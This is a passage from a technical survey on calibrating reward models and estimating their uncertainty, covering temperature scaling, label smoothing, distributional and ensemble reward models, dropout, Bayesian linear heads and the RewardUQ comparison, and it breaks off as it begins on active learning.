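A reward model can have an ECE of zero and still be biased towards long answers. Suppose that in each of 200 pairs, it gives the higher-scoring answer a 70% chance of being preferred. In 100 of them, that answer is the longer one and people prefer it 60 times. In the other 100, it is the shorter one and people prefer it 80 times. The overall frequency is 70%, so the ECE is zero, but the model is overconfident when it scores the longer answer higher and underconfident when it scores the shorter one higher. Computing the calibration error separately for the two groups would reveal this.

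*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) proposes a correction that engineers can apply after training. It treats the reward as the sum of an unbiased reward $r^*$ and a bias $b$ that depends on length:

$$r(x,y)=r^*(x,y)+b(\text{length of }y)$$

The corrected reward is the learned reward minus the estimated bias. Suppose the bias adds 0.2 to the reward per 100 words, and a 300-word answer leads a 100-word answer by 1.0. The correction removes 0.4 of that lead, so the longer answer's predicted chance of being preferred falls from 73% to 65%. A lead of only 0.3 would become a deficit of 0.1, so the correction can also change which answer ranks first.

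It is hard to decide how much of the effect of length is bias. Longer answers sometimes contain more useful information, and a correction that removes every association between length and reward also removes the part due to that information. Annotators may also prefer long answers. In that case 73% could be the right forecast of their choices, and the correction would worsen both ECE and the Brier score on held-out labels, even if it made the reward a better measure of quality. A fair test of the correction therefore needs pairs of similar length, or annotators whose judgments don't depend on length.

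*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) examined how reward models score answers that include a statement of high or low confidence. After being retrained to correct how they treated these statements, two reward models gave higher scores to the low-confidence version of answers that annotators had rejected. This makes them better at penalising unjustified certainty, but the result doesn't show whether their predicted choice probabilities are accurate.

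### Temperature scaling

The simplest repair for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which changes the predicted probability from $\sigma(d)$ to $\sigma(d/T)$, where $d$ is the margin and $T$ is the temperature. Engineers choose the $T$ that gives the lowest log loss on held-out pairs, which satisfies

$$\sum_i \big(y_i-\sigma(d_i/T)\big)\,d_i=0$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if the first option won and 0 if it lost. In other words, the prediction errors cancel out when each is weighted by its margin. If $T$ is above 1, every prediction moves towards 50%, but none crosses it, so the ranking and the accuracy stay the same.

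For the 100 comparisons used to illustrate ECE and the Brier score, the best temperature is 1.55. It changes the 90% predictions to 80.4% and the 60% predictions to 56.5%, cutting ECE from 0.06 to 0.017 and the Brier score from 0.198 to 0.1925. Replacing each prediction with its observed frequency would lower the Brier score to 0.192, so adjusting the temperature alone achieves nearly all of the possible improvement in that score.

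Fitting a single temperature also takes relatively few labels, though 100 are too few. With these data, the range within one standard error of the estimate is about 1.3 to 2.0. With 2,500 similar pairs, it would be about 1.5 to 1.6.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, tested temperature scaling on automatic raters, which are language models prompted to compare two answers. For Gemma-2-9B, it lowered ECE from 12.9% to 8.3% and the Brier score from 0.142 to 0.122, while agreement with the majority label stayed at 80.7%. For Qwen-2.5-7B, ECE fell from 21.0% to 15.3%. These improvements are useful, but both raters remained far from perfectly calibrated. The raters also differ from the models in the table above because they process both answers together, and their preference may change when the order of the answers is swapped.

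Platt scaling adds a constant $b$, so the probability becomes $\sigma(ad+b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are fitted to held-out data. For a comparison between A and B, $b$ should be zero. Otherwise the predicted chances of A beating B and B beating A don't add up to 100%. A nonzero $b$ can make sense if $d$ is the size of the lead and the formula predicts whether the favourite wins.

*WildReward* (2026) reports an ECE of 2.8% after Platt scaling. The researchers fitted $a$ and $b$ on half the pairs in RM-Bench Normal, a test of reward models, and measured ECE on the other half. They describe $d$ as the margin between the chosen and the rejected answer. If they kept the sign of $d$, the chosen answer would win every time by definition, so a large enough $b$ would drive the ECE to zero without improving the reward model. The 2.8% is informative only if $d$ was the absolute value of this margin and the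 outcome was whether the higher-scoring answer was the chosen one.

A temperature fitted to one kind of prompt may not suit another. Suppose that when two responses' scores differ by 2, people prefer the higher-scoring one 88% of the time for code but only 73% for poems. A single temperature fitted to equal numbers of both would predict about 81% for each, too low for code and too high for poems. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives this variation as one reason calibrating reward models remains an open problem. Separate temperatures would help, but each needs its own held-out labels.

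*InfAlign* (2024) measures a different kind of calibration: whether an answer's score matches its rank among other answers to the same prompt. The researchers used a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data to score 100 answers to each of ten prompts. The scores deviated from the ranks on most prompts, and by different amounts. This shows that the spread of scores varies between prompts, but not that the predicted choices were wrong.

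A temperature can also become outdated. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* notes that the distribution of rewards shifts as reinforcement learning improves the policy, which invalidates a correction fitted to earlier answers. In the translation experiment, a temperature chosen on English summaries would have been too low for translated ones, because accuracy fell while confidence barely changed. Engineers need new labels on the policy's current answers to check whether the correction still works.

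### Changing the training targets

Label smoothing tackles overconfidence during training. When A wins, the loss treats the result as a share $1-\varepsilon$ of a win for A and a share $\varepsilon$ of a win for B:

$$L=-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(d)-\varepsilon\log\sigma(-d)$$

With $\varepsilon$ = 0.1, the best-fitting margin for an option that always wins falls from infinity to 2.20, which corresponds to a 90% chance of winning. But smoothing also changes predictions that were already correct. If people choose A with probability $q$, the best-fitting prediction becomes $q(1-2\varepsilon)+\varepsilon$, which turns 80% into 74% and 95% into 86%. Smoothing therefore improves calibration only to the extent that this pull towards 50% offsets overconfidence from overfitting.

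An experiment with label noise gives indirect evidence of how well label smoothing works, because flipping a random share $\varepsilon$ of the labels produces, on average, the same loss as smoothing by $\varepsilon$. When *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* flipped 30% of the labels in UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, the expected calibration error (ECE) on RewardBench fell from 18.3% to 8.6%. Models trained on the flipped labels kept 93% to 95% of their best accuracy on UltraFeedback's own test pairs, but one 7-billion-parameter model kept only 79% on Anthropic's data. Smoothing should reduce accuracy less than flipping because it doesn't add random errors, but an $\varepsilon$ of 0.3 would still turn a true preference probability of 80% into a prediction of 62%.

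Soft labels use the annotators' actual split instead of a fixed $\varepsilon$. If three of five annotators prefer A, the training target is 60%. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* that preference datasets typically reduce such votes to a single majority label. The model then learns to predict a panel's majority vote instead of one person's choice. If 60% of a population prefers A, a majority of five randomly chosen annotators will prefer A 68% of the time, and if 80% prefers A, 94% of the time. A reward model that fits majority labels perfectly will therefore look overconfident when tested on individual choices.

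Soft labels need several annotators per pair, and spending the same budget on more pairs may be better. Li and colleagues compared two ways of training automatic raters with 50,000 labels. One trained the rater to imitate the average of ten labels on each of 5,000 prompts. The other used one label on each of 50,000 prompts and rewarded the rater with $1-(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is its stated probability that the label is 1 and $y$ is the actual label, 0 or 1. This reward is 1 minus the Brier score, so it is highest on average when the rater states the true share of the population that would give the label 1.

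Single labels gave lower error than averaged labels. On new prompts, Gemma's mean squared error against the average of ten labels was 0.076 with single labels and 0.097 with averaged labels. Qwen's was 0.089 with single labels and 0.114 with averaged labels, or 0.103 when the rater also learned to write out its reasoning. Li and colleagues attribute the advantage to the greater variety of prompts, but the two approaches also used different training algorithms, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of how the labels were distributed.

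Zeng and colleagues adjusted the weight of each dataset during training, without changing the labels. For every batch, their method computes the gradient of the loss on each dataset and chooses the weights that make the combined gradient as small as possible. Conflicting gradients then partly cancel, and the remainder reflects preferences that the datasets share. On Anthropic's data, ECE fell from 1.8% to 1.1% for the smallest model and from 2.8% to 1.4% for the 7-billion-parameter model, while accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. The method also produced smaller margins. Temperature scaling can do that without retraining, which makes it the natural baseline.

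### What 60% means when people disagree

A predicted 60% chance that A wins could describe unsure people who each choose A 60% of the time, or a population in which 60% always choose A and 40% always choose B. Both would give the same results in a dataset with one label per pair, and a reward model could be perfectly calibrated in either case. Asking the same people again would distinguish the two cases, because unsure people would repeat their earlier choice 52% of the time, while people with fixed opinions would always repeat it.

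A policy that always gives answer A leaves nobody much worse off if everyone is nearly indifferent, but if the population is split, it leaves 40% of people with the answer they consistently reject.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as an annotator's values or expertise. The paper shows that when hidden context is present, ordinary reward modelling ranks answers by the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average share of votes against the others. This ranking can hide that an answer appeals strongly to some people and offends others.

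The paper's alternative is to learn a distribution of scores for each answer. In one version, the network outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, and the probability of preferring A is

$$P(A\succ B)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is Thurstone's model with a separate spread for each answer. A difference of 0.36 between the means gives about 60% if both spreads are 1, and so does a difference of 3.6 if both spreads are 10.

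Comparisons with other answers help determine the spread. Suppose an answer's mean is 5 points higher than a rival's, and the rival's spread is 1. If the answer's own spread is also 1, it wins almost every time, but if its spread is 10, it wins only 69% of the time. An answer that does only moderately well against both strong and weak rivals is therefore likely to have a wide spread. But a wide spread doesn't prove that the population is split, because individuals who often change their minds would produce the same pattern in anonymous data.

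Treating the two answers' scores as independent can also cause errors. Suppose half of all people are generous and rate A at 9 and B at 8, while the other half are harsh and rate A at 2 and B at 1. Everyone prefers A. But if a model learns the two distributions correctly and draws from each independently, A will win only 75% of the time, because a quarter of the draws pair a harsh rating of A with a generous rating of B. The ordinal reward model also assumes independence.

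### A small ensemble that votes like the population

Halpern and colleagues represent disagreement with several complete reward functions instead of a spread around each score. Each function $r_j$ has a weight $\alpha_j$, the weights sum to one, and each function votes for whichever answer it scores higher. The ensemble's prediction is the weighted share of votes for A:

$$\hat p(A\succ B)=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\alpha_j\,\mathbf 1[r_j(A)>r_j(B)]$$

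The ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if the average squared difference between the share of its reward models that score A higher and the share of annotators who prefer A is at most ε. This is stricter than ordinary calibration because errors on different pairs can't cancel out.

A central theorem is that the number of reward functions an ensemble needs to keep its mean squared error within ε is at most proportional to 1/ε, however large the population. A simple version of the argument draws $k$ annotators at random and represents each with one reward function. For any pair, the expected squared error of their vote is $p(1-p)/k$, where $p$ is the share of the population that prefers the first option. This is at most $1/(4k)$, and some group of $k$ annotators must have an error no larger than the average across groups. So 25 reward functions can keep ε to 0.01, a typical error of 10 percentage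 points, but a typical error of one point might take 2,500.

The theorem shows that such an ensemble exists but not how to find it. Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard, even when there is only one prompt and the vote on every pair is known exactly. This means no efficient method exists unless a large class of problems believed to be hard turns out to be easy.

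The ensemble might need extreme reward functions, but another theorem limits the total weight of these outliers, meaning functions that disagree with the population far more often than necessary. It also shows that removing them worsens calibration only by a limited amount. The guarantee is weak on contested topics. In MultiPref, one of the datasets in the study, an average of 63% of annotators choose the more popular answer, so even the best single reward function disagrees with a random annotator about 37% of the time. At that level, either the limit is so loose that outliers could make up more than half of the ensemble, or the threshold for counting as an outlier is so high that no function can reach it.

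Halpern and colleagues build the ensemble one reward model at a time. They train the first on the observed vote shares and each later one on the errors that remain, then readjust all the weights. They tried this with up to eight models, each based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, on four datasets with several labels per pair. People labeled three of the datasets, while the labels in the fourth, PersonalLLM, come from other models' scores.

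With only two to four reward models, the ensembles had a lower squared error on new prompts than is possible for any single reward function that makes all-or-nothing predictions. The improvement levelled off at about six models. The models ranked 100 answers to the same prompt in clearly different orders, so they weren't copies of each other. They differed least on the Reddit summaries, the smallest dataset.

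The all-or-nothing baseline is easy to beat where opinions are closely divided. On MultiPref, a function that always sides with the majority has a mean squared error of at least 0.137, while predicting 50% for every pair has an error of at most 0.065. Two equally weighted reward functions with exactly opposite rankings would predict 50% for every pair without learning anything about people's preferences. On the Reddit summaries, where an average of 84% agree with the majority, predicting 50% would be worse than siding with the majority, so beating the baseline there requires information about people's preferences.

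An ordinary Bradley–Terry model can also predict 60% for a 60/40 pair with the right margin, so the experiment doesn't show that the ensemble forecasts votes better than the probabilities of a single well-fitted reward model. The ensemble does add a set of consistent viewpoints. Engineers can train a separate policy on each reward function, then either show users several answers, let users choose a policy, or pick a policy at random according to the weights.

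Having few annotators per pair also inflates the measured error. For a 60/40 pair with four labels, even a perfect ensemble has an expected squared error of 0.06, because the observed share varies by chance. This amount is the same for every ensemble, so it doesn't distort comparisons between them, but it hides how close the best one is to the true shares.

A reward model can match the vote split on every pair of answers without showing which answer most people would put first. If half of a population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, every pair splits 50/50 and nobody puts B first. Every pair also splits 50/50 if all six possible orders are equally common, but then a third of people put B first. Only rankings or choices among three or more answers can distinguish these populations.

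### Training automatic raters to match a distribution

As described above, Li and colleagues trained automatic raters to state the share of a population that would prefer one answer. Their best method for Gemma, which used single labels and the Brier reward, raised agreement with the majority label from 80.7% to 87.1% and lowered the squared error against the ten-label average from 0.116 to 0.076. Temperature scaling alone lowered that error to 0.084 and gave a slightly better ECE than training (8.3% against 8.8%). For Gemma, then, training mainly made the rater better at telling pairs apart. For Qwen, training beat temperature scaling on both squared error and ECE (10.2% against 15.3% for ECE).

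The squared error is the best of these figures for judging whether a rater captures disagreement. The study's Brier scores can't come from the same ten labels. If they did, they would exceed the squared error by the same amount for every method, but the gap varies from about 0.02 to 0.04 for Gemma alone. If they use the majority label instead, they reward a rater for confidently predicting the majority's choice, even on pairs where opinion is divided.

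Training also made the raters less sensitive to the order of the answers. Gemma gave the same verdict after the answers were swapped on 89% of pairs, up from 80% before training. Temperature scaling did not change this share.

Gemini 2.5 Flash simulated the population in these experiments, playing a randomly chosen persona for each label, and the personas' disagreements may differ from those of real people. Li and colleagues also tested the raters on 1,000 comparisons that three human experts had each judged. Gemma agreed with the experts' majority 73% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4. But this test scored only the final verdicts, so it does not show whether the raters' probabilities match how human opinion divides.

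## How can a reward model estimate what it does not know?

A well-calibrated forecast of 50% may reflect an even split in people's preferences or a lack of relevant data. A few more labels are likely to change the forecast substantially only if data is lacking. To tell these cases apart, most methods produce many reward models that fit the existing labels about equally well and measure how much their forecasts differ.

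Take ten reward models and one pair of answers. If all ten forecast 50%, the labels have probably settled that the pair is evenly matched. If five forecast 95% and five forecast 5%, the average is still 50%, but the models contradict each other and the labels haven't settled anything. *RewardUQ* writes the variance of the next label $Y$ as the sum of an epistemic and an aleatoric part:

$$\text{Var}(Y)=\underbrace{\text{Var}_\theta[p_\theta]}_{\text{epistemic}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta[p_\theta(1-p_\theta)]}_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

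Here $p_\theta$ is the forecast of a reward model with weights θ, and the variance and the average run over the ten models. The total is 0.25 in both cases. All of it is aleatoric when the models agree, but when they contradict each other, 0.2025 is epistemic and only 0.0475 is aleatoric. A label on the disputed pair gives 0.71 bits of information about which models are right, while a label on the agreed pair gives none. *UBP2* (2026), a method for simulated control, makes a similar split with a different measure of entropy.

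Separating uncertainty about the reward from randomness in people's choices assumes that each answer has one fixed reward and that all the randomness enters through the Bradley–Terry formula. Any spread in the estimated reward then represents uncertainty about that fixed value. Distributional reward models give each answer a mean and a spread, but their spread represents variation in people's judgments, so more labels improve the estimate of this spread but do not necessarily shrink it.

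Many applications need an uncertainty $u$ for a single answer. *RewardUQ* uses it to form an interval around the estimated reward $r$, from $r-\beta u$ to $r+\beta u$, where β sets the width. The highest plausible chance that A beats B is calculated from the top of A's interval and the bottom of B's, and the lowest from the bottom of A's and the top of B's. If A's reward is 1.0, B's is 0.2, both uncertainties are 0.3 and β is 2, the predicted chance that A beats B is 69%, with bounds of 40% and 88%.

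### Ensembles of models, heads and adapters

The most direct way to get several reward models is to train several. Each starts from a different random seed, and some engineers also give each one a different random sample of the comparisons. If member $k$ gives an answer the reward $r_k$, the ensemble's reward is the average $\bar r$ over its $K$ members, and its uncertainty is their standard deviation:

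$$u=\sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(r_k-\bar r)^2}$$

Only the labels push the ensemble's members toward the same predictions, so their predictions should differ most where labels are scarce. But an ensemble of $K$ models needs $K$ times the memory and computation of a single model, in both training and prediction. This is practical for the small networks common in simulated control, whereas five copies of a language model with 32 billion parameters have 160 billion parameters in total.

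An ensemble takes much less compute if its members share one frozen language model, which turns the prompt and answer into an embedding, and only a small head is trained for each member. Each head in *RewardUQ* is a network with two layers of 128 units. With an embedding of 1,000 numbers, each head has about 145,000 weights, so 20 heads add about 3 million, and the language model runs only once per answer. To keep the heads different, the loss can penalise the squared distance between each head's weights and their random starting values. The weights then move away from those values only to fit the labels, so the heads should still disagree on unfamiliar embeddings.

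However, the heads can disagree only about what the embedding represents. If the frozen model gives a correct program and a faulty one almost the same embedding, every head will give them almost the same reward, and the ensemble will show little uncertainty about the difference.

Low-rank adapters change the language model itself while adding a moderate number of parameters. An adapter keeps a weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, giving $W+BA$. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries, while a rank-16 adapter for it has about 131,000. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, built a five-member ensemble on a 7-billion-parameter model by training only 1.25% as many parameters as the model has. The adapters take little storage, but each one alters the computation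 inside the model, so a prediction still requires running the model once per member.

Adapter ensembles may be worth the extra resources they need. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier work found them about as useful as ensembles of whole models for picking the best of several answers, whereas ensembles that differed only in the last layer helped little.

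### An arbitrary constant can look like disagreement

Comparisons leave a constant undetermined for each prompt, so each member of an ensemble can learn a different one. Suppose three members give answers A and B the rewards 3 and 2, 0 and −1, and −3 and −4. All three have a margin of 1 and give A a 73% chance of winning, but the standard deviation of each answer's reward across members is 3. Intervals of β = 2 standard deviations either side of the mean run from −6 to 6 for A and from −7 to 5 for B, so the bounds on A's chance of winning are practically 0% and 100%. These bounds suggest almost total uncertainty about the choice, even though all three members make the same prediction.

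Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that the constants also make the median or minimum of the members' rewards meaningless. They add a penalty to the loss that pulls the two rewards in each labelled pair towards a sum of zero:

$$\gamma\,(r_{\text{win}}+r_{\text{lose}})^2$$

where γ is a small positive number. In the example, perfect centring would give all three members the rewards 0.5 and −0.5. The standard deviations would be zero, and both bounds would equal the forecast of 73%. Reward models trained on ratings of individual answers don't need this correction, because the ratings fix the constant.

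*RewardUQ* uses the same penalty and calls it a crucial step that practitioners often overlook. But its search for the best settings turned the penalty off in the head ensemble for three of the ten base models, so centring isn't always necessary. Centring is also unnecessary when engineers compute the standard deviation of the margins or forecasts, because the constants cancel before the members are compared. However, training a policy to avoid uncertain answers requires an uncertainty for each answer, and the constants affect that uncertainty.

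### Members that share a pretrained model

An ensemble's disagreement is a good guide to its errors only if its members make different errors, and members fine-tuned from one pretrained model may make the same ones. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this by pretraining a language model five times from different random seeds and fine-tuning each result five times, giving 25 reward models for each task and model size. On held-out pairs like the training data, the 25 were almost equally accurate. The 3-billion-parameter models, for example, averaged 71.4% accuracy on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points.

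The reward models differed much more on answers that one of them had selected as the best of many. Models from other pretraining runs gave these answers clearly lower rewards than models from the selecting model's own run did. An ensemble made only of models from that same run would therefore have understated the uncertainty about the selected answer. The gap persisted in larger models.

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, found that an ensemble's disagreement was only weakly linked to its errors, and they suspect the same cause.

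Pretraining can also give reward models shared biases. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the model based on Google's Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, and the one based on Meta's Llama scored variations of "Freedom" highest. Christian and colleagues then trained their own pairs of reward models with identical data and settings. The gap between the Gemma and Llama versions narrowed early in training but stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. Training on about 100,000 comparisons largely removed it, but a gap remained between these models and one based on Qwen, a Chinese model family.

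Five reward models based on Llama could all share its bias toward "Freedom", so their scores for that word would differ little. Mixing model families would reveal that they score it differently. However, the experiments used one-word answers, so they don't show how large the effect is for ordinary replies.

Members of an adapter ensemble may also be too similar because training normally starts with the matrix $B$ at zero, so every member begins as the same network apart from its head. Zhai and colleagues found that plain adapter ensembles estimated uncertainty poorly, and added a loss term that encourages diversity. It stacks the members' $A$ matrices and divides the sum of the stack's singular values by the square root of the sum of their squares. This ratio is larger when the matrices point in different directions. For five members whose matrices each have perpendicular rows of equal length,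 the ratio is √5, or about 2.2, times as large when the members are mutually perpendicular as when they are identical. The term encourages the weights to differ, but networks with different weights can still give the same rewards.

By contrast, *LoRA-Ensemble* (2024) found that adapter ensembles were more diverse than ensembles of separately trained networks, both in their weights and in the functions they computed. Its tests did not involve reward models. How similar an ensemble's members are may therefore depend on the task and the training settings.

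Training ensemble members from different pretraining runs doesn't fully solve the problem either. Eisenstein and colleagues note that ensembles tend to estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between winning and losing answers, but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. In one of their examples, every member gave a positive reward to a long-winded reply that didn't answer the question.

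### Dropout at prediction time

Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step, which discourages the units from relying on each other. Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing this after training. The engineer runs the network several times on the same input, with different units switched off each time, and uses the standard deviation of the outputs as the uncertainty. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) explains that the method needs only one trained network with ordinary dropout layers, and that the extra computation comes from the repeated runs.

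*RewardUQ* applies dropout to a language model trained with direct preference optimisation, whose implicit reward depends on how much training has changed an answer's probability. The dropout comes just before the final layer, so the earlier layers need to run only once. Each of 20 random masks then gives the answer a slightly different probability and so a different reward.

It is less clear what the resulting spread means. For a linear head with weights $w_i$ and features $z_i$, where dropout removes each feature with probability $q$ and scales up the others to compensate, the variance of the reward is

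$$\frac{q}{1-q}\sum_i w_i^2z_i^2$$

This formula doesn't include the number of labels, so two heads with the same weights get the same uncertainty even if one was trained on a hundred comparisons and the other on a million. Raising $q$ from 5% to 10% also roughly doubles the variance, even though what the model has learned hasn't changed.

In *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) tested Monte Carlo dropout on simple curves with a gap in the training data. Two Bayesian methods gave narrow uncertainty intervals near the data and wider ones in the gap and beyond the ends. Dropout gave intervals of similar width everywhere. Combining several dropout networks with different random starts made the intervals widen where data was missing, but that requires training several networks, as an ensemble does. The networks were tiny, with two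 layers of 32 units in the one-dimensional tests, and the researchers say that rejecting the method outright would require more experiments.

Zhou and Biyik also cite doubts about dropout, and instead track uncertainty with a Kalman filter in a small subspace of the network's parameters.

### A Bayesian linear head

For a linear head on a frozen language model, engineers can calculate the uncertainty without training several models. The reward is $\theta\cdot z$, where $z$ is the embedding of the prompt and answer. Before seeing any labels, the method assumes that each weight in θ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $1/\lambda$. After training, the Laplace approximation describes the plausible weights by a normal distribution centred on the fitted ones, and takes its covariance Σ from the curvature of the loss at that point:

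$$\Sigma=H^{-1},\qquad H=\lambda I+\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i(1-p_i)\,(z_i^+-z_i^-)(z_i^+-z_i^-)^\top$$

Here $z_i^+$ and $z_i^-$ are the embeddings of the winner and loser of comparison $i$, and $p_i$ is the fitted probability of that result. The sum is the Fisher information of the labels. A sharply curved loss means that even a small change in the weights would fit the labels much worse, so the covariance is small. The uncertainty of a single reward is

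$$u=\sqrt{z^\top\Sigma z}$$

and replacing $z$ with the difference between two embeddings gives the uncertainty of a margin.

Suppose the embedding in the earlier example has only two features, truth and length, λ is 1, and the data contain 100 comparisons in which the true answer is also the longer one and the fitted model gives it an 80% chance of being preferred. Before any labels, the uncertainty of the margin is 1.41 both for such a pair and for a short true answer against a long false one. After the labels, it falls to 0.25 for the first kind of pair but stays at 1.41 for the second. The method therefore picks out the comparison that would separate truth from length, which the dropout formula can't do.

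This estimate requires a matrix with one row and one column for each feature, so an embedding of 1,000 numbers needs a million entries. Engineers can compute the matrix after ordinary training, as *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) does for a head with about 512 parameters.

The matrix is harder to update, because every $p_i$ changes whenever the weights do. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (2024) therefore leaves out the factor $p_i(1-p_i)$, so a new label only adds one term. *RewardUQ* does the same. This shortcut treats a 99/1 pair and a 50/50 pair with the same feature difference as equally informative, although the 99/1 pair has only about 1/25 of the Fisher information. In the example, the shortcut lowers the uncertainty for the familiar kind of pair from 0.25 to 0.10.

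Applying the formula to single answers also brings back a form of the constant problem. The embedding encodes the prompt as well as the answer, and whatever two answers to the same prompt have in common cancels from $z^+-z^-$. The labels therefore never reduce the uncertainty about the weights on these shared features. That uncertainty increases $u$ for every answer to the prompt but does not affect the choice between them.

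The Bayesian head, like an ensemble of small heads, ignores uncertainty about the frozen embedding. Yang and colleagues extend the Laplace approximation to the weights of an adapter by replacing $z$ with the gradient of the reward with respect to those weights. This captures uncertainty about more of the model, but the approximation is less accurate. With a linear head, the distribution of plausible weights has a single peak, which a normal distribution can describe reasonably well. With a deep network, the distribution can have many peaks because very different weights can fit the same data. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* explains that an approximation confined to one peak systematically underestimates epistemic uncertainty.

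### RewardUQ compares four methods

*RewardUQ* compares how well four methods estimate a reward model's uncertainty. Most other studies of uncertainty in reward models use one method and test only whether it helps in some application.

| Method | What produces the spread | What training changes | Largest base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of small heads | 20 heads | The heads | 32 billion parameters |
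| Ensemble of adapters | 8 adapters of rank 16 | The adapters and their heads | 4 billion |
| Dropout with implicit rewards | 20 random masks | The language model | 4 billion |
| Bayesian linear head | A formula | The head | 32 billion |

The researchers started from two families of language models. Qwen 3 is a general-purpose family, which they used in sizes from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The Skywork reward models, from 0.6 to 8 billion, are versions of Qwen 3 already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. The researchers trained each method on three datasets: UltraFeedback (about 62,000 comparisons), Skywork's public preference data (77,000), and the data for the Tulu 3 language model (273,000). They ran all the final tests on RewardBench.

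A prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two answers don't overlap. A good method should be confident when it is right and unsure when it is wrong, so the study's ranking score rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident mistakes:

$$\text{RS}=\frac{c_{\text{right}}}{a+0.2(1-a)}-\frac{c_{\text{wrong}}}{(1-a)+0.2a}$$

Here $a$ is the accuracy, and $c_{\text{right}}$ and $c_{\text{wrong}}$ are the shares of all pairs that the model gets confidently right and confidently wrong. A model that is right on 80 of 100 pairs, and confident on 50 of those and on 4 of its 20 mistakes, scores 0.60 − 0.11 = 0.48. If it were confident about every pair, its score would fall to 0.40. But a model with 90% accuracy that has no uncertainty estimate, and so is always confident, would score 0.62. A higher score can therefore come from better accuracy alone.

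The study also introduces a calibration error for the bounds. A lower bound is wrong only if it is too high, so the expected bound calibration error (EBCE) sorts the lower bounds into bins and counts only violations:

$$\text{EBCE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{n}\max\left(\bar p^{\,\text{low}}_m-\bar y_m,\,0\right)$$

where $\bar p^{\,\text{low}}_m$ is the average lower bound in bin $m$ and $\bar y_m$ is the share of options in it that won. If the lower bounds in a bin average 70% and the options won 65% of the time, the bin contributes 0.05 times its share of the data. If the bounds average 40%, it contributes nothing. The upper bounds give the same error, because an upper bound of 80% on A's chance of winning is the same as a lower bound of 20% on B's chance of winning. Bounds of 0% and 100% for every pair would have an EBCE of zero, so a low value shows that the bounds are safe but not that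 they are informative.

For the 0.6- and 4-billion-parameter Qwen models trained on UltraFeedback, all four methods had an expected calibration error (ECE) below 0.1 and an EBCE below 0.01. Across all configurations, ECE was typically below 0.1 and EBCE below 0.04, but EBCE rose sharply for the ensemble of small heads on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Most of the smaller models' forecasts were near 50%, and those further from 50% were slightly overconfident.

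The Bayesian linear head had the best ranking score in most settings but did worse than the ensemble of small heads on UltraFeedback. The choice and size of the base model mattered most. Both methods that rely on a frozen language model improved greatly when they started from a Skywork reward model, but with plain Qwen they did worse than the adapter ensemble and dropout. This makes sense because a head can use only the features in the embedding, and the Skywork models had already learned features that predict preferences. The gain came from both higher accuracy and more confident correct predictions.

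Larger models brought diminishing returns, which *RewardUQ* attributes to their greater overconfidence. *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* (2024) found a related problem in image classifiers. When networks were trained on a fixed set of handwritten digits, the epistemic uncertainty from both ensembles and dropout fell as the networks grew, even though the same data had to determine more weights. On photographs, uncertainty dipped for large networks with little training data, where the researchers had expected it to peak.

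Different settings could also change how the methods rank. The researchers set β to 0.5 for the Bayesian head but to 2 for dropout and the ensemble of small heads. A larger β widens the intervals, so fewer predictions count as confident. They tuned the other settings on UltraFeedback alone.

*RewardUQ* didn't test active querying or policy training, because those results also depend on factors other than the uncertainty estimates. Its metrics don't directly measure whether the most uncertain forecasts are the ones that new labels would change most, which is what matters when an algorithm chooses its own comparisons. *ActiveUltraFeedback*, by some of the same researchers, uses an ensemble of small heads to choose comparisons.

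## How does an active learner choose the next comparison?

An active learner repeatedly gathers a pool of unlabelled pairs, scores each pair, sends the highest-scoring ones to an annotator, and refits the reward model with the new answers. The rule that assigns the scores is called the acquisition function.

The pool of candidate comparisons can be large because only the selected ones need labels. In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) drew 500 prompts for each round of their language-model experiments, with ten answers to each prompt. Ten answers make 45 pairs, so each round had 22,500 possible comparisons. From 20,000 of these, the acquisition function selected between 125 and 1,000 for labelling, depending on the experiment.

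The amount of computation needed for refitting depends on the uncertainty estimator. An ensemble retrains every member on all the answers so far, while Zhou and Biyik's Kalman filter uses only the latest answer.

### Unsure forecasts and disagreeing models

The simplest rule picks the pair whose forecast is nearest 50%. Suppose $K$ reward models fit the existing labels about equally well, model $k$ gives option 1 a probability $p_k$ of winning, and the average of these forecasts is $\bar p$. The least-confident rule maximises the entropy of the average forecast:

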